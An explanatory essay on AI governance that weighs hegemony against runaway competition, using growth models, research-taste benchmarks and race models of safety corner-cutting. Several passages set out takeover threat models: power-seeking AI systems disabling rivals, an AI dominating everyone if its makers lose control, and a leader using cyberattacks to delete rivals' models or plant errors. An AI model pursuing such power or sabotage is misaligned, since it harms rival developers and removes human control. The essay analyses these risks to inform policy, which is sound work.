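# Hegemony or Runaway Competition: How the Long-Run Outcome of AI Development Changes Which Interventions Matter Most

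## Two possible outcomes and three kinds of intervention

Advanced AI may change who holds power, and people in AI governance (the study of how states, companies and the law should handle AI) worry about two ways this could turn out. In hegemony, one actor, whether a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system, gains so much power that no rival or group of rivals can constrain it, and it keeps that power. In runaway competition, several strong actors go on competing under such pressure that each has to give up things it values to avoid losing, and none can stop alone.

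A measure that helps against hegemony can make runaway competition worse. One example is releasing a strong open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. The release reduces the advantage of any company or state that was pulling ahead, because everyone else now has something nearly as good. But it also brings in new competitors and gives existing ones less reason to wait.

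The question came up in practice in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. Its debut set off an industry campaign against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The campaign's open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories. The letter also lists faster innovation as a benefit, but someone who fears runaway competition would see that speed as a danger. The signatories admitted that a developer cannot easily take back a release.

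Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never wanted a ban. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the US and use them for "permanent military superiority". The signatories also feared too much power in one place, but they had in mind a handful of closed-model companies.

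### Hegemony and the singleton

A 2026 post, *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, defines a hegemon much as above but adds that the actor gets there by wielding superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Because of the condition about groups of rivals, being the strongest is not enough if the next two actors can join forces. The post therefore compares how fast the leader reaches a self-sustaining level of power ("escape velocity") with how fast the threatened actors notice, agree and act. On this view, a ten-year transition to superintelligence is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a quick one.

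The limiting case of hegemony is a "singleton", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

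That definition covers both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, so it doesn't require cruelty. It also covers a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice. Bostrom included cases with nobody in charge, such as all advanced cultures converging on the same values, or a moral code spreading because its followers favoured one another. Those cases stretch the concept well beyond hegemony, but they suggest that a world could coordinate without a ruler.

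According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could prevent arms races, or a race to colonise space that burns up resources. It could also stop one state from gaining a decisive technology and using it against everyone else. That state might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argued that a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by a winner.

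The drawback of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state goes bad today, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. With good enough surveillance, it might last indefinitely. This would be a case of lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse.

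Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His historical evidence was the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This seems weak evidence for a singleton, because a world of three or four very large units would fit the trend just as well.

### Multipolar worlds and the multipolar trap

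A multipolar world has several actors of roughly comparable power, who may cooperate or compete. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes an extreme version in which people, AI agents and institutions cooperate under shared norms, with no central authority. The essay gives a partly economic case for hope: AI assistants could reduce the time and money needed to find partners, bargain and enforce deals. According to the essay, such a world would still face a continuing risk that one of its members attempts a takeover. Keeping it cooperative would therefore take continued effort, but it would not be in runaway competition.

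The best-known account of how competition runs away is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after an ancient god of child sacrifice. It describes what Alexander called multipolar traps, in which many actors compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to follow or disappear. In the end, everyone has about the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island survive slightly more often if they give up art to look for food, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Later writers call such losses value erosion.

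The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, is the simplest version of the trap. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between taking time over safety and rushing. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

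One reply is that real actors are not wholly selfish. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that setting selfishness at 95% instead of 100% goes a long way towards an escape. With the payoffs above, that is not enough. If A gave 5% of its weight to B's payoff, rushing against a careful B would still be worth 3.8 to A, and being careful only 3. The weight on B's payoff would have to exceed 25% before A preferred to be careful. A small weight can be enough where rushing gains little and hurts the other side a lot, but the gain from reaching superintelligence first may be very large.

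Alexander's own solution was more drastic. He hoped for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. He thought that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers and voters had so far kept such traps in check, but that technology would weaken these restraints. In a 2026 essay, Goedecke condenses the argument to the claim that reputation and institutions can slow a race to the bottom for a while, but only a single dominant power can end it for good. On this view, the cure for runaway competition is a singleton, which makes everything depend on that one power.

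Goedecke doubts that AI will produce a hegemon free of internal competition. Today's language models run as many copies at once, and copies with separate tasks might bargain and defect much as people do. A commenter on *Will there be an AI hegemon?* instead expects copies of the same AI to coordinate much better than humans or AIs from different companies, which would help the biggest organisations keep growing. If Goedecke is right, one actor could dominate the world and still have runaway competition inside it. Dictators already have a mild form of this problem, since they depend on generals and cronies with their own interests.

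### From a lead to dominance

Much of the worry about hegemony comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this feedback would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all result more likely.

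Those months are the lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The gap in capability can grow even if the lead time stays constant. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 2%. Economists have tried to model the conditions under which progress would speed up like that. Followers can shorten the lead time by copying. Amodei says that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

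A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain its position indefinitely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it. A state that could ruin its rivals but not survive their retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

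Whether a lead is decisive depends in part on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to strategic and military studies. AI can shift this balance in ways that are hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a tool that finds software flaws, which helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

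Making attack easier favours the leader only in some cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence impenetrable. Either would neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent and bring the leader closer to hegemony, although the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. In the case of biological weapons, Amodei fears that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. That would put mass destruction within reach of many actors without making any of them a hegemon.

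The prospect of hegemony also intensifies the competition. If states believe the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, each state that races to protect itself alarms the others, and they speed up too. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues add that the race could end with one state dominating the rest, or with an AI dominating them all if its makers lose control of it. Intense rivalry is therefore weak evidence against eventual hegemony, since it may produce the hegemon.

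### What one can do about either outcome

Slowing consolidation means delaying or blocking one actor's rise to dominance. For example, Amodei proposes to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's own production is limited, and he argues that without American chips it cannot build stronger models than the US. But holding back one candidate for hegemony lengthens another's lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the fear other governments may have that the US would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their countries' survival.

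Preserving pluralism means keeping capability, access and decision-making spread across many actors. Open-weight release is the obvious example. Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), where he called himself neutral. He wrote that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, but that they also make it impossible to keep criminals from using it. He also noted that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it as a frontier lab could. If so, a release spreads access more than the ability to compete at the frontier, and it affects both a would-be hegemon and the race less than it first appears to.

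Slowing competitive dynamics means reducing the pressure on rivals to develop or deploy AI faster than they think wise. One measure, which Amodei supports, is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. If nobody can skip the test, rushing no longer earns the extra point shown in the table above. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government's cooperation.

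Any of these measures can aim to prevent an outcome, delay it, or make it better if it comes. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes measures of each kind. Keeping democracies from turning autocratic once AI matches human abilities is prevention. Slowing the intelligence explosion, which has its own section in Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, is delay. Better governance of superintelligence could improve even a world in which one actor had won. The distinction matters most when an outcome is hard to avoid. Effort spent on preventing it is then mostly wasted, and delay helps only if people use the time. Work on what kind of hegemon or competition the world gets could still help.

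The choice among these interventions depends on which outcome is the stronger tendency and which would be worse. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn that a wrong answer to the first question results in either overreaction to leads that would have faded or neglect of the conditions that make early advantages last. The second question matters because measures trade a lower chance of one outcome for a higher chance of the other. Suppose an open-weight release lowers the chance of lasting hegemony by five percentage points and raises the chance of runaway competition by ten. Other effects aside, the release is worthwhile only if hegemony would be more than twice as bad as runaway competition.

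## Growth models of whether a leader pulls away

The likelihood of hegemony depends first on whether a small lead grows. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra warns that if an intelligence explosion turned those months into a large gap in capability, the leader could keep its best models for its own use, and governments might have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

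### A six-month lead under three growth laws

Suppose a leader and a follower move along the same capability path, with the follower six months behind. Capability here means some quantity for which doubling makes sense, such as the amount of useful research an AI system does in a day.

Under exponential growth, capability doubles at a fixed interval, and the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's is 2^(lead/doubling time). A six-month lead gives a ratio of 2^(6/3), or 4, if the doubling time is three months, and 2^6, or 64, if it is one month. The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

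Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every month. After a year the leader has had twelve months of progress and the follower six, so the ratio of their capabilities is 2. After five years the leader has had sixty months and the follower fifty-four, so the ratio is 1.11. It keeps shrinking towards 1.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple case is x = 1/(t* − t), where x is capability, t is time in months and t* is a "singular date" at which the formula gives infinity. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader. Twelve months before the leader reaches its singular date, its capability is 1/12 and the follower's is 1/18, a ratio of 1.5. One month before that date, they are 1 and 1/7, a ratio of 7.

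| Growth law | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2 after one year, 1.33 after two, 1.11 after five |
| Exponential, doubling every three months | 4 throughout |
| Exponential, doubling every month | 64 throughout |
| Hyperbolic | 1.5 twelve months before t*, 2 at six months, 3 at three months, 7 at one month |

No real quantity reaches infinity, so hyperbolic growth has to slow down before t*. In this example, the ratio would pass 64 only about three days before t*. A steady one-month doubling would give the leader a bigger advantage for almost the whole period. So a lead keeps growing in proportion only if growth is faster than exponential, but fast exponential growth can also make a lead very large.

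Which law applies depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find. Growth economists often model this by setting a technology's growth rate equal to research effort divided by S^β, where S is the technology's current level and β measures how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(1−β). This gives the hyperbolic law above if β is 0, exponential growth if β is 1, and linear growth if β is 2. The leader's proportional lead therefore widens if β is below 1 and slowly shrinks if β is above 1.

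*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. In its toy example, two economies follow the curve e^(t²), and one is ahead by one unit of time. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. This curve doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, so the argument doesn't require growth as extreme as hyperbolic growth.

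All these examples assume that both sides follow the same path. If one side grows faster, even ordinary exponential growth will widen the gap between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, about half its actual rate, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by the end. A leader might also improve on its original path by securing minerals, power sites or patents before others see their value.

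### What a would-be singleton needs

The ratio between a leader's capability and its rivals' can grow without the leader yet dominating them. To become a singleton, an AI system or company would need a lead over its nearest rival, so close races make this outcome less likely. It would also need good returns to self-improvement. If each gain in capability speeds up further progress in proportion, growth is exponential. If the returns are weaker than that, growth slows and may level off. Levelling off would make a singleton less likely, though one could still emerge if the leader levelled off far above everyone else.

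The doubling time has to be much shorter than the lead as well. Training a successor model now takes about three to six months, so a company with a six-month lead would get through one or two cycles before its rival reached the same starting point. Even a one-week lead would be enormous if an AI could rewrite itself within hours, as early arguments for an intelligence explosion often imagined. Developers can improve the software around a model faster than the model itself, so some gains could come sooner than the next training cycle, though it is unclear how far these would go.

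Finally, the leader has to turn its capability into power while the lead lasts. The quickest way may be a cyberattack on rival laboratories. The leader could delete a competitor's models or insert small errors into its code that take months to find. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections, or earning enough money to buy up all the chips, would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

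These conditions are demanding, and there are several reasons to expect that they won't be met and that a handful of powers will remain. Larger training runs show diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in a model's error takes a multiple of the resources. New chips, data centres and power stations take months or years to build, however capable the AI system that orders them. And if the leader doesn't win quickly, the others have time to combine against it.

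Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of people and chips devoted to research has grown quickly, which suggests diminishing returns. The equation above can produce an explosion even with some diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by about a factor of three each year. If research effort doubled each year over the same period, β would be about 0.6, and a lead would grow once AI did the research. If effort quadrupled each year, β would be about 1.3, and the lead would shrink. Whether a lead would grow therefore depends on how one counts research effort, which includes researchers' hours, their skill and the computing power they use for experiments.

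### Evidence from AI doing AI research

Forecasters used to rely on expert judgement to estimate how good AI is at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions. It tested everything except the choice of problem. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip. Every run used the same coding agent, so that a model couldn't score well just by being good at programming. Each run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

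The main score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The scores of the leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

The measure of how good the models' final results were has grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. A six-month lead would therefore amount to a factor of 4 in computing time but about 1.3 in final results. The difference suggests diminishing returns within each task, because a model that matches the expert in half the time doesn't get much further in the time left over. The computing time saved is still valuable to a company short of chips, which can use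 it for other experiments.

Even the faster trend doesn't clearly meet the condition that the doubling time be much shorter than the lead, since a six-month lead allows only two three-month doublings. The trend also comes from models released by several companies, whose progress depended on people, money and new chips. It shows that AI is getting better at designing experiments, but not how much that ability speeds up development of the next model.

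Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None had a component that was missing from the existing literature. Some forecasters think an intelligence explosion would need such new ideas, but their absence here is hard to count as evidence against one, because the human experts' submissions had none either.

The tasks were tidier than most frontier research because each had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Efficiency fell by a similar proportion for both models, so there is no sign that progress is slower on messier problems.

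Models may be weaker at choosing research problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a model with better ideas than theirs would also score badly.

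Jaffe and Sherburn then put their numbers into two growth models. In one case in the AI Futures Project's model, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research contribution arrive sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and in 88% with the TasteVal trend. The calculation assumes that problem selection improves as fast as experimental design and that the trend holds at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation.

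The other model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, gives a threshold above which algorithmic progress sustains itself. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, research effort has to rise by more than 0.154 (in logarithmic units, very roughly 15%) for each point on a general index of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a rise of about 0.09, which is below the threshold, but their estimate left out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn add it, algorithmic progress sustains itself for most of the plausible range of one other parameter, the return to researcher quality.

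That result depends on AI directing all the experiments. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The first company to automate the last third could therefore gain more than one would expect from its earlier progress. Its rivals would start the same loop when they reached full automation, and the outcome would again depend on how many doublings the leader had completed by then.

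### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether a leading country could win through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. In the essay's simplest model, countries don't trade, and each one's output follows Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its starting output and k sets the pace. A country that starts twice as large reaches the date when the formula gives infinite output in half the time, even without a head start.

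Countries that trade freely with each other grow together. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. The US and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought thinks a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution could take the US alone to about 70%.

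Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Semiconductor production, for instance, has essential steps in many countries. But if losing trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. At the growth rates in question, it might also recover quickly. Threatening to cut off trade could be enough to get it favourable terms.

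A bigger obstacle is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would make much of their money by helping people abroad use what they already have. An AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. In the most likely version, the US and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

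A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would become harder during an intelligence explosion, because once AI systems do all the research, no employee knows the secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut it off. The argument about copying seems plausible for research secrets, but less so for chips and robots, because anyone who gets hold of one can take it apart.

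Growth may also stop short of the point where these arguments apply. A technical note on catch-up growth from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, models the same feedback loop, in which machines produce output that is invested in more machines. The size of the boom depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out and whether land, energy or materials run short. A leader could avoid some of these limits by expanding into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought thinks expanding into space would help a dominant country stay dominant, but would make a country dominant only if a modest advantage on Earth let it take nearly everything in space.

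### Attacking before rivals can defend

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a more hostile route in their work on the "polarity problem", the question of how likely a single superintelligence is to shape the future. They assume that autonomous, power-seeking AI systems will try to disable their rivals. The follower starts developing after the leader, with a delay called the lag time (LT). Each system needs the same takeoff time (TT) before it can begin preparing an attack, which takes AT, or a defence, which takes DT. A successful attack disables the rival for good, and a defence completed in time always works.

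The leader can attack at TT + AT. The follower is safe from LT + TT + DT onwards. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

AT < LT + DT.

If the follower is six months behind, an attack that takes four months succeeds however quickly the follower can defend itself. If the attack takes twelve months and the defence takes three, the follower survives because its defence is ready after nine months, three months before the attack would finish.

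The result depends heavily on the inputs. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who expects lags of months but attacks and defences that take days might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. They tentatively argue for values that favour the leader, partly because someone attacking a computer system needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But as both sides invest more, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage could shift to the defender.

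Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the shape of the growth curve doesn't matter, because takeoff time cancels out. Bostrom had argued that it does. In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it becomes superintelligent at month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the project a decisive strategic advantage.

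Part of the disagreement is about how the model should represent capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that more advanced systems would have shorter attack and defence times, so the growth curve can still matter by changing those times. They also accept that the curve would matter directly if a stronger attacker were more likely to succeed, a possibility the simple model excludes. In most conflicts strength affects the chance of success, so Bostrom's view seems closer to the truth. The inequality is still useful because it separates the time a leader has from the time it needs.

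In a more detailed version, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain. Say victory is worth 10, leaving the rival alone is worth 4, and a failed attack is worth 0. Attacking is then the better choice if the chance of success is above 40%. If retaliation makes a failed attack worth −10, the chance has to be above 70%. A leader might therefore hold back even if it could win, especially if it isn't sure it is the leader.

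Extra rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat every one of them. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all would be about 66%. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks. The model leaves out bargaining because it assumes that neither side could trust the other to keep a deal. If AI systems could make binding agreements, several could survive even when the leader could win.

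### Outrunning a coalition

Rivals can also join forces, as states have often done against a rising power. The 2026 post on AI hegemons, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, asks whether the leader can reach escape velocity before its rivals act together. The answer depends on how much power the leader has, how quickly it gains more, how readily its rivals combine, and how much power they would have together.

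The six-month example gives a rough idea of how large a coalition must be to outweigh the leader. Suppose several followers are all six months behind and can simply add their capabilities together. If capability doubles every three months, the leader has 4 times as much as each follower, so five followers outweigh it. If capability doubles every month, it takes 65. In the hyperbolic case, two followers are enough one year before the singular date, but eight are needed one month before it. A coalition that is large enough early on can therefore become too small while its members are still negotiating.

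Simple addition also overstates the coalition's strength, because its members have to trust each other with secrets and chips and will repeat some of each other's work. If they lost half their combined capability this way, they would need nine members instead of five to outweigh a leader with a fourfold advantage.

The post came out of a public argument in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, but added that he wouldn't bet on it. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called the story completely false and said the company worried about concentrated economic power.

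The post takes the possibility of a leader pulling away seriously because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. It describes a path from about $10 billion a year to tens of trillions in less than four years. Revenue would have to keep doubling about every four months to reach $20 trillion in four years. As early signs of resistance, the post points to a price war started by Meta, the joint campaign for open weights and the US government's disputes with Anthropic. It concludes that the other actors together are still stronger than the leader. However, signing a shared letter takes far less cooperation than sharing chips and research, so these signs are better evidence that rivals have noticed the leader than that they could stop it.

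The post recommends watching revenue growth for companies and shares of AI computing power for countries. Both are easy to follow, but they measure only the leader's progress, not how long its rivals would need to form a coalition.

AI might change how well each side works together. Large organisations have trouble growing partly because coordination becomes harder with size. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of an AI loyal to a single person could take over much larger parts of the economy than companies control now. *What fully automated firms will look like*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes a scenario in which copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies would share one set of aims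 instead of each working for its own promotion.

A commenter on the hegemon post made a similar argument, which the poster accepted. AI can speed up negotiation for everyone, including companies that want to form a coalition. But if copies of one AI trust each other more than they trust a competitor's AI, the leader gains more from each new copy than a coalition gains from each new member. Another commenter added that this holds both for AI systems that follow instructions and for those that share their makers' values. If so, progress in making AI reliable would also make it easier for one company to grow without limit.

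The size of this advantage is unknown, and Goedecke's doubt that copies would always cooperate applies here too. Followers also have copies of their own AI systems, so better coordination inside each company would help the leader only if larger companies benefited more, or if a coalition of different AI systems remained much harder to manage than one large company.

### The parameters that decide the answer

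| Parameter | A lead tends to become dominance if | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | it is several times the doubling time | People can estimate it for released models, less well for secret ones |
| Difficulty of further improvement (β) | it is below 1 once AI does the research | Nobody has measured it for a fully automated laboratory; Jaffe and Sherburn measured one ingredient |
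| Speed of copying | followers cannot keep up by copying | Known only for research that people do |
| Attack and defence times | AT < LT + DT for every rival | Unmeasured for advanced AI |
| Time to form a coalition | the leader reaches escape velocity first | Historical cases only |
| Coordination among AI copies | it works much better within one company than between companies | Unmeasured |

Lead time and doubling time matter most at the beginning. If capability doubles every three months and the leader is six months ahead, a few followers acting together can still match it. With monthly doubling or sustained faster-than-exponential growth, they probably can't, unless copying shortens the lead. According to the models, hegemony is a serious possibility under those conditions, but current evidence doesn't establish that the conditions will hold.

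The biggest unknown is how long it takes to turn capability into power. Benchmarks such as TasteVal can measure how quickly AI is improving at research, and better ones could narrow the range for β, but they can't show whether a company six months ahead could disable its rivals' data centres before the rivals secured them, or how soon governments would step in if it tried.

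## Race models of when rivals would slow down

If a lead in AI can turn into dominance, it is worth taking risks for. Game theorists have modelled how much safety rivals would give up to win it, and when they would rather slow down together. The results depend mainly on how much worse losing is than winning, and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing.

### Cutting safety to finish first

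*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones start from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

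A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. At this equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

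The result changes if the teams know more. When every team knows every capability, the leader wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.9 leaves 10%. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't need to. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

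| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column, except that more teams lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner is then dangerous only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely with more teams. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

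Ignorance is always safest in this model, because no team can tell that it is in a close race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Openness can lower the risk if rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they learn that they are close and cut more corners. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), an actor that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability. The leading AI companies can compare their released models and are only months apart, so their situation is closer to the one in which openness raises the risk.

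When every team knows its position in the race, helping followers catch up shortens the lead and gives the leader a reason to cut safety. This is a drawback of preserving pluralism. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, which would usually make an accident less likely but would concentrate power. Their model leaves out what a dominant winner might do with that power.

### When a pause is in each country's interest

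In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), it can be. The paper models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing for safety. A country that pauses can still win, because pausing in the model means taking complete precautions and accepting slower progress.

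Four quantities drive the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 when the countries are level and rises as the frontrunner pulls ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 0 when losing safely is as good as winning and 1 when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, sets how far the gap and the extra speed from racing decide who wins.

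A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, and both countries get −C if there is a catastrophe. If both race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Take two level countries with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.50. A country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. But each win is now worth only 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55, so its expected payoff is 0.45. Repeating the calculation for the other cases gives one country's payoffs, which are the same for its rival:

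| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **Country races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each country does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Both outcomes are stable, so the countries' problem is trust. With C = 1, racing against a pausing rival would yield 0.57, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

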